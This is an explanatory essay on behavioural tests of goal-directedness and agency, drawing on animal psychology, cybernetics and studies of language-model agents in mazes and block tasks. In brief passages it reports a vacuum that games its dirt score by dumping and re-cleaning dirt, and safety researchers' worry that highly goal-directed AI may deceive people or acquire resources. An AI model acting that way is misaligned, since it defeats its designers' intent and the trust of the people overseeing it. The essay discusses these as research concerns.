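# Behavioural tests of goal-directed agency and initiative in AI systems, and whether they can tell choice from search

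## What a test of agency is supposed to show

An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, as humans and other animals do. Researchers disagree about the extent to which computer programs count as agents, and the question matters more in practice now that companies sell language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Behavioural tests are one way to make progress on it. They judge a system by what it does under controlled conditions, without looking inside it. Psychologists developed these tests for animals and infants, and some AI researchers now borrow them. The main difficulty is that a fast search through possibilities, or a large store of ready answers, can produce much of the behaviour that people take as a sign that a system wants an outcome and chooses how to get it.

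In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Garry Kasparov describes the first game of his 1996 match, as world chess champion, against IBM's computer Deep Blue. The computer moved a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. He saw no forced way for it to win the pawn back, but the offer broke up Kasparov's pawns and opened the board, and he might have made the same move on instinct. He had never seen a machine play like this. Deep Blue won the game, and he later learned that it had calculated far enough ahead to see that it would regain the pawn six moves later, so it had not calculated the move as a sacrifice.

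Kasparov wondered whether a chess sacrifice counts as intelligent when a machine makes it for quite different reasons than a person would. The narrower questions about agency are whether the program pursues winning, whether it chose the sacrifice, and whether it initiated anything on its own.

There is a fair case that Deep Blue aimed to win. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung counts a chess engine as goal-directed in a minimal sense, because ascribing to it an aim such as capturing the queen can help an onlooker understand its play. A pocket calculator does not meet this standard, because it does not keep seeking out or restoring any state of affairs. Deep Blue compared a vast number of continuations and kept the best, but philosophers disagree about whether that can ever amount to choosing. The machine did not initiate anything, since people arranged the match, started the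 clock and decided what would count as a win.

A robot vacuum cleaner starts more of its own activity than Deep Blue does but compares fewer alternatives. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, describe a "smart" model that learns a map of the room by wandering about, sets off from time to time to check the dust, and switches itself on or off as the dust level varies. Nobody orders any particular run, yet such a machine can work by a fixed rule that compares no alternatives. Its initiative is also limited, because the manufacturer set the task of cleaning and the machine only determines when to do it.

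### Agents, policies and goals

Definitions of "agent" range from very loose to fairly strict. In their textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig count anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. They concede that this includes a pocket calculator, and they offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. The standard conception in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* ties action to intention, though the entry allows that beings incapable of intentional action may still be agents. Industry definitions also vary. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) sets OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", beside Anthropic's, which centres on the language model directing its own process and tool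 use.

In its more technical sense, a "language-model agent" is a language model that runs in a loop with tools or memory, so that its outputs have effects which it then observes. The term describes how engineers build the system. Whether the system pursues goals is an open question, which the tests are meant to answer.

A policy is the rule, learned or written, that gives a system's action (or the probability of each action) in each situation. Russell and Norvig illustrate the idea with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. Its policy is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. One can also write the policy as a table that lists an action for every possible history of readings. Russell and Norvig call this table the agent function and distinguish it from the agent program, the mechanism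 that produces the actions.

Different programs can produce the same table. One might use search, which means generating possible actions or solutions, evaluating them, and keeping the best one it finds. Another might use a stored policy, which returns an action for each situation without comparing alternatives when it acts. An outside observer can in principle fill in the table by trying every history, but in practice sees only a few rows. Even in the two-square world, with four possible readings at each step, histories of up to ten steps make about 1.4 million rows.

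A goal is an outcome that a system acts to bring about, and goal-directedness is the degree to which a goal organises the system's behaviour. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for those the system is supposed to prefer. In chess, it could assign 1 to a win, ½ to a draw and 0 to a loss. The utility function a machine maximises can rank outcomes differently from the way its designer would. Russell and Norvig point out that a vacuum cleaner scored by how much dirt it picks up in a shift can maximise its score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again.

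Kasparov exploited a milder gap of this kind. Chess computers of the time evaluated positions mainly by the pieces on the board. In the remaining games he therefore avoided giving Deep Blue anything concrete to calculate towards, and he reports that it then drifted without a plan. This is one player's account of one match, but if he was right, Deep Blue pursued things that usually go along with winning, and "it pursues winning" was only roughly true.

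### Seven capacities and no single scale

The computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton divide agency into seven capacities. The table lists them, with a rough assessment of the two machines on each.

| Capacity | What it involves | Deep Blue | Robot vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Detecting and representing the environment, one's own state and the available behaviours | The position and the legal moves | A map of the room; the dust level |
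| Goal-directedness | Having or acquiring goals or a value function, and directing resources at them | Good positions, mostly in terms of material | A clean floor |
| Expectation | Assigning expected values to available behaviours | Extensive | Little or none |
| Decision-making | Selecting and initiating behaviour by expected value or other criteria | Plays the move with the best evaluation | Switches on or off by a dust reading |
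| Planning and self-monitoring | Forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time | Many moves ahead, within one game | Slight |
| Learning | Revising expectations when outcomes do not match them | Did not adjust to its opponent | Learns the room |
| Autonomy | Exercising the other six without outside control | Finds moves unaided; people start each game | Begins its own runs |

They see no sensible way to add these capacities up. They treat each capacity as a dimension and each system as a point in the resulting space, where different kinds of agent may turn out to be clusters of points. Deep Blue is far ahead of the vacuum cleaner on expectation and planning but behind it on learning and arguably on autonomy, so the question of which is "more of an agent" has no useful answer. Dung also argues for a profile, with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the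 world without someone else's help), planning, and acting for reasons. By contrast, Ferreira (2026), in the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sets a minimum of five elements and holds that a system lacking any one of them is not an agent, however capable it is otherwise.

The profile view seems the better guide for testing, since it requires experimenters to specify which capacity a test is for. But the seven capacities are not independent: expectation combines the first two, and autonomy is defined through the other six. The lists also differ on what counts as choice, so two people could agree on every fact about the sacrifice and still disagree about whether Deep Blue chose it. A program that picks the move with the highest expected value fully meets Chai and Railton's description of decision-making. Acting for reasons, as Dung describes it, requires more, possibly including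 the ability to represent one's reasons as reasons and to endorse or reject them. Nothing in Kasparov's account suggests that Deep Blue could do that.

### Observe, change one thing, compare

Chai and Railton place the larva of a sponge, which swims towards light and looks for a spot on the reef to settle, near the bottom of their range. They contrast it with a grain of sand tossed about by the current. They note that the two may follow similar paths, so watching them would not be enough to tell them apart. Moving the light might be, because only the larva would be expected to change course in response. In a behavioural test, the experimenter likewise observes what a system does, changes one feature of the situation that should matter under one explanation but not another, and compares the system's behaviour before and after the change.

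Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, takes her model from the case of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Sceptics suspected the trainer of signalling, but Hans performed just as well with the trainer away, and an official inquiry in 1904 declared the abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied other conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading questioners' faces to know when to stop tapping. Removing the trainer was also a controlled change, but it ruled out only signals from the trainer, not cues from other questioners.

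The same design works on a language-model agent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate small text mazes. In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent had to fetch a key. It succeeded every time. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the shortest route went towards the key. They conjecture that the model learned to associate keys with progress from games in its training data. That explanation is untested, but the comparison shows that something besides reaching the goal influenced the agent's route.

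A performance score would have missed this almost entirely. The agent reached the goal in 100% of runs with the door and 98.9% without it. Scores mislead in the other direction as well, since a system may fail because it is weak and not because it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model puts to use:

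$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

Here $R$ is the result on a task, $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the result a system with the same abilities would get by using them fully. Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. If random picks average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would support 18 cm, and it builds 16.5 cm, then GD is 0.5. Each model also did the measuring job by itself, to provide an estimate of its skill. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger job. On another task, no model performed perfectly, but two scored close to full marks for goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed.

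These tests took place in March and April 2025, and newer models have long since surpassed the ones tested, but the distinction between having an ability and using it does not depend on those models. The measure is limited because it covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained towards finishing quickly may take too few measurements because it is pursuing that other goal.

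Besides observing behaviour, researchers can inspect a model's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues did both, training small classifiers, called probes, to decode a map of the maze from that activity. The maps were coarse, with around 70% of cells correct. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map, which suggests that many apparent mistakes were sensible given the model's inaccurate map. Behaviour alone would hardly have revealed this. But a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. When the researchers altered the activity directly, the model's actions changed only if they intervened at every layer at once.

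Inspecting a system's internals still requires saying what the goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask how any method, behavioural or internal, could tell the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it in under a certain number of minutes. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong for this example, since an experimenter can make a quick win impossible and see whether the player still tries. But their argument does show that a test can only decide between goals that somebody has thought to distinguish.

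### Why the answer matters

The simplest use of a test of agency is prediction. Someone who knows what goal a system is pursuing can anticipate what it will do in untested situations, which a record of past successes does not allow. Safety researchers worry more specifically about excessive goal-directedness, which Everitt and colleagues describe as a prerequisite for an AI system to pursue a longer-term end by unethical or unsafe means, such as deceiving people or acquiring resources. A measure of goal-directedness would let developers watch for excess during training, though Everitt and colleagues admit that developers could also use it to make systems more goal-directed.

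The third use of a test of agency is in assigning responsibility. For now, responsibility generally falls on the maker or the user, and Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the goals. They ask what should happen when a self-driving car that has passed every applicable safety standard causes an accident while its human co-pilot is taking due care, so that nobody seems to be at fault. They suggest holding the system itself accountable in some form, for instance by restricting its resources or freedom of action, but this makes sense only if the system has goals that a restriction can hinder.

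None of this depends on whether the system is conscious. Dung defines agency so that it does not presuppose experience, but grants that the relation between the two remains an open question. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have experiences, but they still take agency seriously. They compare AI agents to corporations, which pursue goals, outlive their members and pay fines. The law holds corporations to account without supposing that they have unified minds.

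## Reaching the same end by different routes

The oldest behavioural mark of goal pursuit is that the end stays fixed while the route to it varies. The classic statement is in the psychologist William James's textbook *The Principles of Psychology* (1918; first published 1890). Iron filings fly straight towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card for ever and never pass round its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing stands between them, but if someone builds a wall, he soon climbs it or finds another way to reach her. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely."

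James took pursuing ends and choosing means together as the criterion of mind, but either can occur without the other. Romeo's detour is good evidence that reaching Juliet governs what he does, but weaker evidence that he chose the detour, since a system might have only one alternative and switch to it by a fixed rule.

James's own book describes an awkward case of this kind, in which a headless frog uses its right foot to wipe acid off its right knee. If the experimenter has amputated that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Some physiologists of the time concluded that the spinal cord acts for a purpose. James reported their argument without endorsing it, and in the next chapter he compared the regularity of such movements to that of a jumping-jack. He also admitted that an onlooker who cannot perceive an animal's consciousness might not be able to tell its automatic acts from its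 voluntary ones, because both suit the circumstances.

### Detours in animals

The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler ran a long series of detour experiments with chimpanzees at a research station in Tenerife, mostly in 1914. In each, as he explains in *The Mentality of Apes* (1925), he blocked the direct path to some food and left a roundabout one open. He wanted the animal to be able to see the whole situation. Edward Thorndike had earlier shut cats and dogs in cages whose release mechanisms they could see only in part, and Köhler objected that an animal cannot apply its intelligence to something hidden from it.

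Köhler learned little from watching chimpanzees go round simple barriers because they did it so readily, so he tried the easiest versions on other animals and a child. He led a dog into a blind alley beside a house and put food on the far side of the fence that closed the alley off. The dog hesitated, turned right round, and ran out of the alley and round the fence in one smooth curve. A girl of fifteen months, in a similar alley, looked along it, laughed and trotted round to the object she wanted. Hens mostly rushed to and fro in front of the wire. Some eventually got round, but apparently only when the detour did not start by leading them away from the food.

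An animal that rushes about for long enough will sometimes happen on a clear path to the food, so reaching the food proves little by itself. Köhler therefore looked at how the animal moved. In a genuine solution, it typically stops, turns, and covers the whole route in one unbroken run, while a lucky solution consists of separate dashes that happen to add up. He thought any practised observer could see the difference. That is plausible for a hen, but the method is of little use for a program that moves one square at a time, so experimenters have to compare the program's success rate with that of random movement, or its route with the shortest one.

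The dog also failed once, just after it had run round a wire fence to get food that Köhler had thrown some distance beyond it. When he dropped food immediately behind the same fence, right in front of the dog, it stood pushing its nose against the wire, though it evidently wanted the food and was able to make the detour. Köhler suggested that the nearness and smell of the food had blocked the idea of going round.

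Other trials showed that an animal can reach a goal without seeing the route. Köhler let a chimpanzee called Sultan watch him throw a banana out of a high window, then closed the shutter. Sultan at once left by the door, went down the corridor and out through a second door, and searched the ground under the window. He knew the building but could see almost none of the route. The psychologist Edward Tolman later argued, in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), that rats too learn something like a map of a maze and not just a chain of turns. An animal with a map can take a route it has never practised, so new detours are better evidence than familiar ones.

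### Purpose as feedback

Machines can also keep the same end while varying their path. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, used this to define purpose for both animals and machines. Their essay helped found cybernetics, the study of control in both. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

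On their definition, behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A clock does not qualify. Its maker had a purpose, but its orderly movement heads for no particular final state. A torpedo that seeks its target does qualify, because it works by negative feedback: its error, meaning the gap between its present state and the goal, corrects its next movement. In the simplest case, if $x_t$ is the machine's position at step $t$, $g$ is the goal and $k$ is the strength of the correction, then

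$$x_{t+1} = x_t + k\,(g - x_t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad g - x_{t+1} = (1-k)(g - x_t).$$

With $k = 0.5$ the error halves at every step, wherever the machine started and whatever has disturbed it. With $k = 2.5$ the machine overshoots by more each time, so an error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

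On this account, there is nothing mysterious about acting towards a future state, because only the present error guides the action. The account also allows for degrees of prediction. An amoeba follows a source wherever it is, while a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes still more prediction, because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path.

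But finding a detour is different from correcting an error. A machine that always reduces its distance to the goal will get stuck at a wall if the only way round starts by moving away from the goal, which is roughly the problem the hens had.

### The detour test on simple machines

Put together, these ideas give a procedure:

1. Watch the system under ordinary conditions and name a candidate goal.
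2. Block its usual route, leaving open another that it can detect and is able to take.
3. See whether it reaches the same end by the new route, and does so more often than undirected movement would.
4. Repeat with other obstacles, including some where the way round first leads away from the goal.

The last step matters for a ball rolling downhill. Suppose the candidate goal is the valley floor. The ball rolls past small stones and reaches the same place from many starting points, which looks like a fixed end with a varying path. But if someone digs a shallow hollow in the slope, the ball can stop there, because it would have to go up before going down again.

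A thermostat does better, because if someone opens a window, the heating runs longer and the room returns to 20 °C. But if someone disconnects the heater, the thermostat has no other way to warm the room. An engineer could add a second heater that comes on whenever the first fails. The thermostat would then pass this version of the test too, but by a rule the engineer wrote, so it would be in much the same position as the frog with its left foot.

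A guided missile turns when its target turns, so its path differs on almost every flight. If a cliff is in the way, a missile that only homes in on the target will hit the cliff, while one with a map and a route planner can fly round it. A system that copes with moving targets may have no way of dealing with walls, so whether it passes the test depends on which obstacle the test uses.

### The wasp that repeats itself

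The best-known example of an animal failing such a test is *Sphex*, a genus of digger wasp. The female paralyses a cricket, drags it to the threshold of her burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, a wasp did this forty times. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of behaviour that looks thoughtful but is mindless routine.

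Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its origin and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also described another colony of the same species whose members dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham, working with an American species, saw a wasp do so the fifth time. Wooldridge's probable source mentions the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out.

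In the most extensive trial that Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey up to fifteen times. Twelve repeated the inspection to the end and ten broke out of the loop. Five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

Even the wasps that kept going may have been behaving sensibly. Some digger wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so they cannot skip it without learning a new movement. Brockmann thought that going back in also helps to deal with prey that easily gets stuck in the entrance. Moving the cricket also undoes a step rather than blocking the wasp's route, so repeating the step is a reasonable response. Breaking the loop does not prove insight, since a response that weakens with repetition would also end it. The biologist Walter Teschner saw better evidence of flexibility in a wasp of a related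 genus on a steep slope. It lost its caterpillar six times while turning round. On the seventh attempt it gripped the caterpillar by the middle, dragged it above the hole and braked it with its legs while it turned.

Keijzer suggests that people kept telling the simpler story because it suits both those who think insects are quite unlike minds and those who think human minds are mechanisms too. He also suggests that people stop seeing a creature as an agent once someone else has it under complete control. If he is right, an experimenter's impression of agency is a poor measure, and counts like Brockmann's are much better.

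### A language model among walls

Arghal and colleagues' maze experiments on GPT-OSS-20B amount to a large detour test. The model saw each grid in full and moved one square at a time. The 300 grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floor to mazes without loops. The model had ten runs on each grid, and a run ended if it reached one and a half times the length of the shortest route.

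Accuracy was the share of moves that lay on a shortest route from the model's current position. For example, if the shortest route takes ten moves and the model takes one step away from the goal, it needs twelve moves in all. Eleven of those are correct, so its accuracy is 92%. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floor to 66.6% in the mazes. So the model found its way around walls, but less reliably as the detours became harder.

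Arghal and colleagues then checked whether this depended on the layout of the grids. They reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes keep the shortest route the same length, but a model that simply tended to move right and down, for example, should do worse on some of the altered grids. They found no significant difference in any of their measures, and the estimated effects were small, though this does not prove that there was no difference.

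Results from the tests with keys were more mixed. When the model needed the key to open a door, at least 98.6% of its moves were correct at every stage, but it sometimes fetched the key even when there was no door. In another version, the grid had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent indifferent to keys would probably do so in about half. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grid with no key. A system can evidently be good at taking detours towards the goal its experimenters named while something else also influences its route.

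The maps that probes decoded from the model's internal activity placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids. They showed the walls poorly, which fits the drop in accuracy among dense walls. Another probe, which tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, found some trace of a plan that faded quickly for later moves. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activity from before the model reasoned in text and 66.5% using activity from afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It got the first five moves all right at most 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

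It is less clear that the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves. On average, about 87% of its moves were right for the real grid and 82.5% were right for the map, so the map is at best an imprecise copy of whatever the model uses. The researchers could change the model's moves only by altering every layer at once. When they replaced the activity in a single layer with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, the move did not change in any of 456 attempts.

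Arghal and colleagues also tried hiding most of the grid and revealing cells only when the model came near them. GPT-OSS-20B then backtracked needlessly and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, did the same, although it did not bump into walls. Newer models have overtaken it, so the result is weak evidence about what language models can do now. Arghal and colleagues suspected that the models had not trained on similar problems. They dropped this condition from the main study because they could not tell whether the failures came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness.

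### Trying and being able

A system that stays on the wrong side of a wall may not be pursuing what lies beyond it, or may be pursuing it without being able to find the way. A bare detour test runs these together, and it tends to flatter capable systems. Everitt and colleagues designed their measure to keep them apart, by comparing a model's result with the best that its abilities allow. Formally, that upper limit is

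$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}] = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_c} \mathbb{E}[R_\pi],$$

where $\Pi_c$ is the set of all policies with the model's level of relevant capability, $c$.

Nobody can list all those policies, so the researchers estimated the limit by simulation. For the two-block tower, they first recorded the errors a model made when it only had to measure. They then added a random error from that record to the true height of each block in a set, picked the two blocks that now looked tallest, and noted their true combined height. If the blocks are 9, 8 and 7.5 cm tall, and the errors make the last two look like 7.6 and 7.8 cm, the simulated model picks the 9 and 7.5 cm blocks and gets 16.5 cm instead of 17. The average over 10,000 such rounds is what a model with that measuring skill should achieve if it uses the skill fully.

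Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks. One was the tall tower. In another, the model had to work out how to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible. A third task also required it to build the two towers, and a combined task required it to measure the blocks first. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially where they had to gather information, and they ranked in roughly the same order across tasks.

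The task of dividing the blocks and building the towers comes closest to a detour test. Each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, so the model had to recover from moves it had not intended. Irrelevant Wikipedia passages also appeared occasionally. This was the task on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to full marks for goal-directedness. The two GPT-4 models were nearly perfect at building a tower to order when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the others on the whole task. They would have seemed ordinary on a test that counted only successes, but they scored lower on goal-directedness because they left more of their ability unused.

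Some of the shortfall might come from working through a longer conversation. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the same subtasks one by one, within a single conversation of similar length. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the task themselves, so length was not the whole explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash also did better on the tall tower when its instructions included "really go for it", and worse when they said that its answer did not matter. Neither phrase changes the model's skill, which supports the view that the measure reflects something besides skill. Even with encouragement, the model fell well short of what it could have done.

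A low score is good evidence that a model left some ability unused, but only moderate evidence that it pursued the goal half-heartedly. Köhler's dog would score badly at the near fence, because it could go round and did not, but anyone watching it push at the wire would have called it motivated. A model might likewise have every skill a task needs and fail to see how to combine them. Everitt and colleagues looked for this in the models' written reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although on three of the four tasks they needed a nudge to realise that their first arrangement might not be the best.

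### A perfect score for a shortest-path algorithm

Arghal and colleagues used A* (pronounced "A-star") to find the correct moves in their grids. A* is a standard algorithm that extends the most promising partial routes until one reaches the goal. Because its moves define the correct ones, it gets 100% on their accuracy measure. If someone adds a wall, it finds the shortest way round, even if that means first moving away from the goal. A useless key doesn't change its route. Given the rules about doors, it can plan to fetch a key when a locked door blocks every other route. It would also score 1 on Everitt and colleagues' scale, since it makes full use of its abilities on every run.

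A single run of A* produces only a list of moves, which would fail if a wall went up across the route halfway through the journey. A programmer can solve this by having A* run again after every move, from its current position. It then has the kind of feedback that Rosenblueth and colleagues required, and it can also get round walls, which their torpedo could not.

One response is to accept the result and count A* as goal-directed in a minimal sense. Dung describes a chess engine this way, and A* arguably qualifies on similar grounds, because its route depends on where the goal and obstacles are. Someone who requires more of an agent will reply that the goal is just a pair of coordinates supplied by the programmer, and that the algorithm would plan a route to any other square in the same way. Harder mazes would not settle the disagreement, because A* can solve those too.

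## Acting for the sake of an outcome

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it expects food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the movement. The rat gets fed either way, so its repeated success does not show which explanation is right. Animal psychologists therefore use a stricter notion than William James did. They call an action goal-directed if it depends both on what the animal expects the action to cause and on what that result is now worth to the animal. They call it a habit if a familiar situation triggers it whatever the result is worth.

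In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) restate criteria they proposed in 1990. They hold that explaining an animal's action by its mental states requires experimental evidence that the action comes from a desire combined rationally with an instrumental belief, meaning a belief that the action causes the thing desired. For the lever press, the animal must believe that pressing brings food and must desire food. If it loses either the belief or the desire, it should stop pressing.

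Heyes and Dickinson made their criteria strict because people so readily explain behaviour in terms of wanting. People can say that a sunflower turns towards the light, or that a mimosa folds its leaves when touched, because it wants something, just as they would of a cat at a door. Heyes and Dickinson argue that nobody should take such explanations literally until researchers can specify conditions under which the explanations would be wrong.

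### Making the reward worthless

Outcome devaluation removes the desire and leaves the belief alone. It has three steps:

1. Train the animal to perform an action, such as pressing a lever, that brings a particular food.
2. Take the lever away and make the food worthless to the animal, for instance by making it ill after it eats the food or by letting it eat its fill.
3. Bring the lever back and count the presses, without delivering any food.

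Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a different food whether or not they pressed. They then injected the rats with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, pairing the injection with the lever food for some rats and with the other food for the rest. Both groups became ill and came to dislike a food, but only the first group lost its reason to press. In the test, the first group pressed less than the second.

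In each rat's experience, pressing the lever had brought good food and never illness. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is now bad. A rat pressing out of habit would have pressed as much as before, because nothing had weakened the connection between seeing the lever and pressing it.

This reasoning depends on withholding the food during the test. If each press delivered the spoiled food, the rat could learn during the test that pressing leads to something nasty, and even a pure habit would fade. But rats also gradually stop pressing a lever that gives them nothing, so experimenters need a comparison group or a second lever. In the two-lever design, a rat presses one lever for pellets and another for sugar solution, and then eats its fill of one of the two foods. If it then presses less only on the lever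 for that food, general sluggishness cannot explain the drop.

Long training can change the result. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies in which extensively trained animals often kept performing the action after experimenters had devalued the reward. The usual explanation is that the action had become a habit. When experimenters disrupted the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that supports habits, animals remained sensitive to devaluation. A rat can therefore press for the sake of food early in training and out of habit later. Devaluation tests whether an action is goal-directed at a particular time, and a rat that fails the test is still an agent.

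Overtraining does not reliably produce habits in people. De Wit and colleagues tried it five times in healthy people and failed each time, as Schulz and Scheuber (2026) note in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*

An animal can also fail the test because the experimenter has not changed what it wants. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a researcher who makes rats thirsty instead of hungry, expecting this to change how much they want sugar solution. If the rats work for it as before, the researcher might conclude that they were not working for the sake of the drink. But rats adjust after such a switch if they have previously had both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Apparently, they have to taste each one while thirsty to learn what it is worth to them in that state. A failure is therefore weaker evidence than a success, and the same caution applies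 to machines.

### Cutting the link between action and result

Contingency degradation leaves the desire alone and removes the belief. The food stays as good as ever, but it now comes whether or not the animal acts. One simple measure of the link is the difference that acting makes to the chance of the outcome:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no action}).$$

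Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 10% of the ten-second periods in which it presses, and never otherwise, so $\Delta P$ is 0.1. The experimenter then starts delivering a pellet in 10% of the periods in which the rat does not press, which reduces $\Delta P$ to zero. Pressing is still followed by food as often as before, so a habit maintained by reward should persist, but a rat that presses because pressing makes food more likely should stop. The rat might also press less because the free food has filled it up, so experimenters can again use two levers that earn different foods and give away only one of those foods.

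An omission schedule goes further by delivering food only if the animal does not act. Heyes and Dickinson show the record of a pigeon that pecked at a small visual stimulus because it had learned that the stimulus signalled food. Under the omission schedule, every peck cancelled the food, and the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Food then followed the stimulus again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

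The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had defended animals in such experiments. Some chicks, for example, kept approaching a food bowl although this mostly kept them from the food. They still reached it about 30% of the time, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this does not fit the pigeon's cycle of pecking and holding back. If the pigeon pecked because it believed that pecking brings food, then getting food by holding back should have weakened that belief, but instead it started the pigeon pecking again.

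Heyes and Dickinson also argue in their reply that evolution has made much of an animal's behaviour suit its needs in its normal surroundings, so the behaviour looks rational whether or not the animal represents what it is doing. They want to know whether the individual's own psychology is rational, and they see no way to find out except by testing the animal where the usual connections between actions and outcomes no longer hold. The dispute matters for machines because engineers and training procedures fit them to their normal surroundings in much the same way.

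### Machines whose actions have new effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a definition for machines that resembles the one from animal psychology. A system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

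Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can set off left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability $p = 0.75$ and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. If finding the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, the expected value of setting off to the right is

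$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,$$

against 0.30 for the left. If the cheese is usually on the left instead ($q = 0.1$), the two values change places. They also change places if the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slides the wrong way ($p = 0.25$). Moving the cheese changes what reaching the right-hand square is worth, as devaluation does, while changing the ice alters what the mouse's choice brings about. At $p = 0.5$, it makes no difference which way the mouse sets off, which is the counterpart of free pellets. A mouse that acts for the sake of cheese should adapt to all of these changes, provided it has had enough trials to notice them.

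The method can also separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenter arranges for the mouse to get cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If the mouse wanted to be on the right only because of the cheese, it should stop adjusting to changes in the ice. If it keeps adjusting, it apparently values being there for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm that works out from experiments which variables are decisions and which are ends. They prove the algorithm correct under several assumptions, including that the agent always responds optimally to changes it knows about, which no real mouse does.

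A thermostat fails the test. Suppose it turns on the heater whenever the room is below 20 °C, and someone replaces the heater with a cooling unit. At 17 °C the thermostat turns the unit on and leaves it on as the room gets colder. But turning the dial down to 15 °C changes its behaviour at once. One can think of the dial as recording which temperature is desirable, so the thermostat passes something like a devaluation test. It still meets only half of the psychologists' definition, because it has no information about what its switch does.

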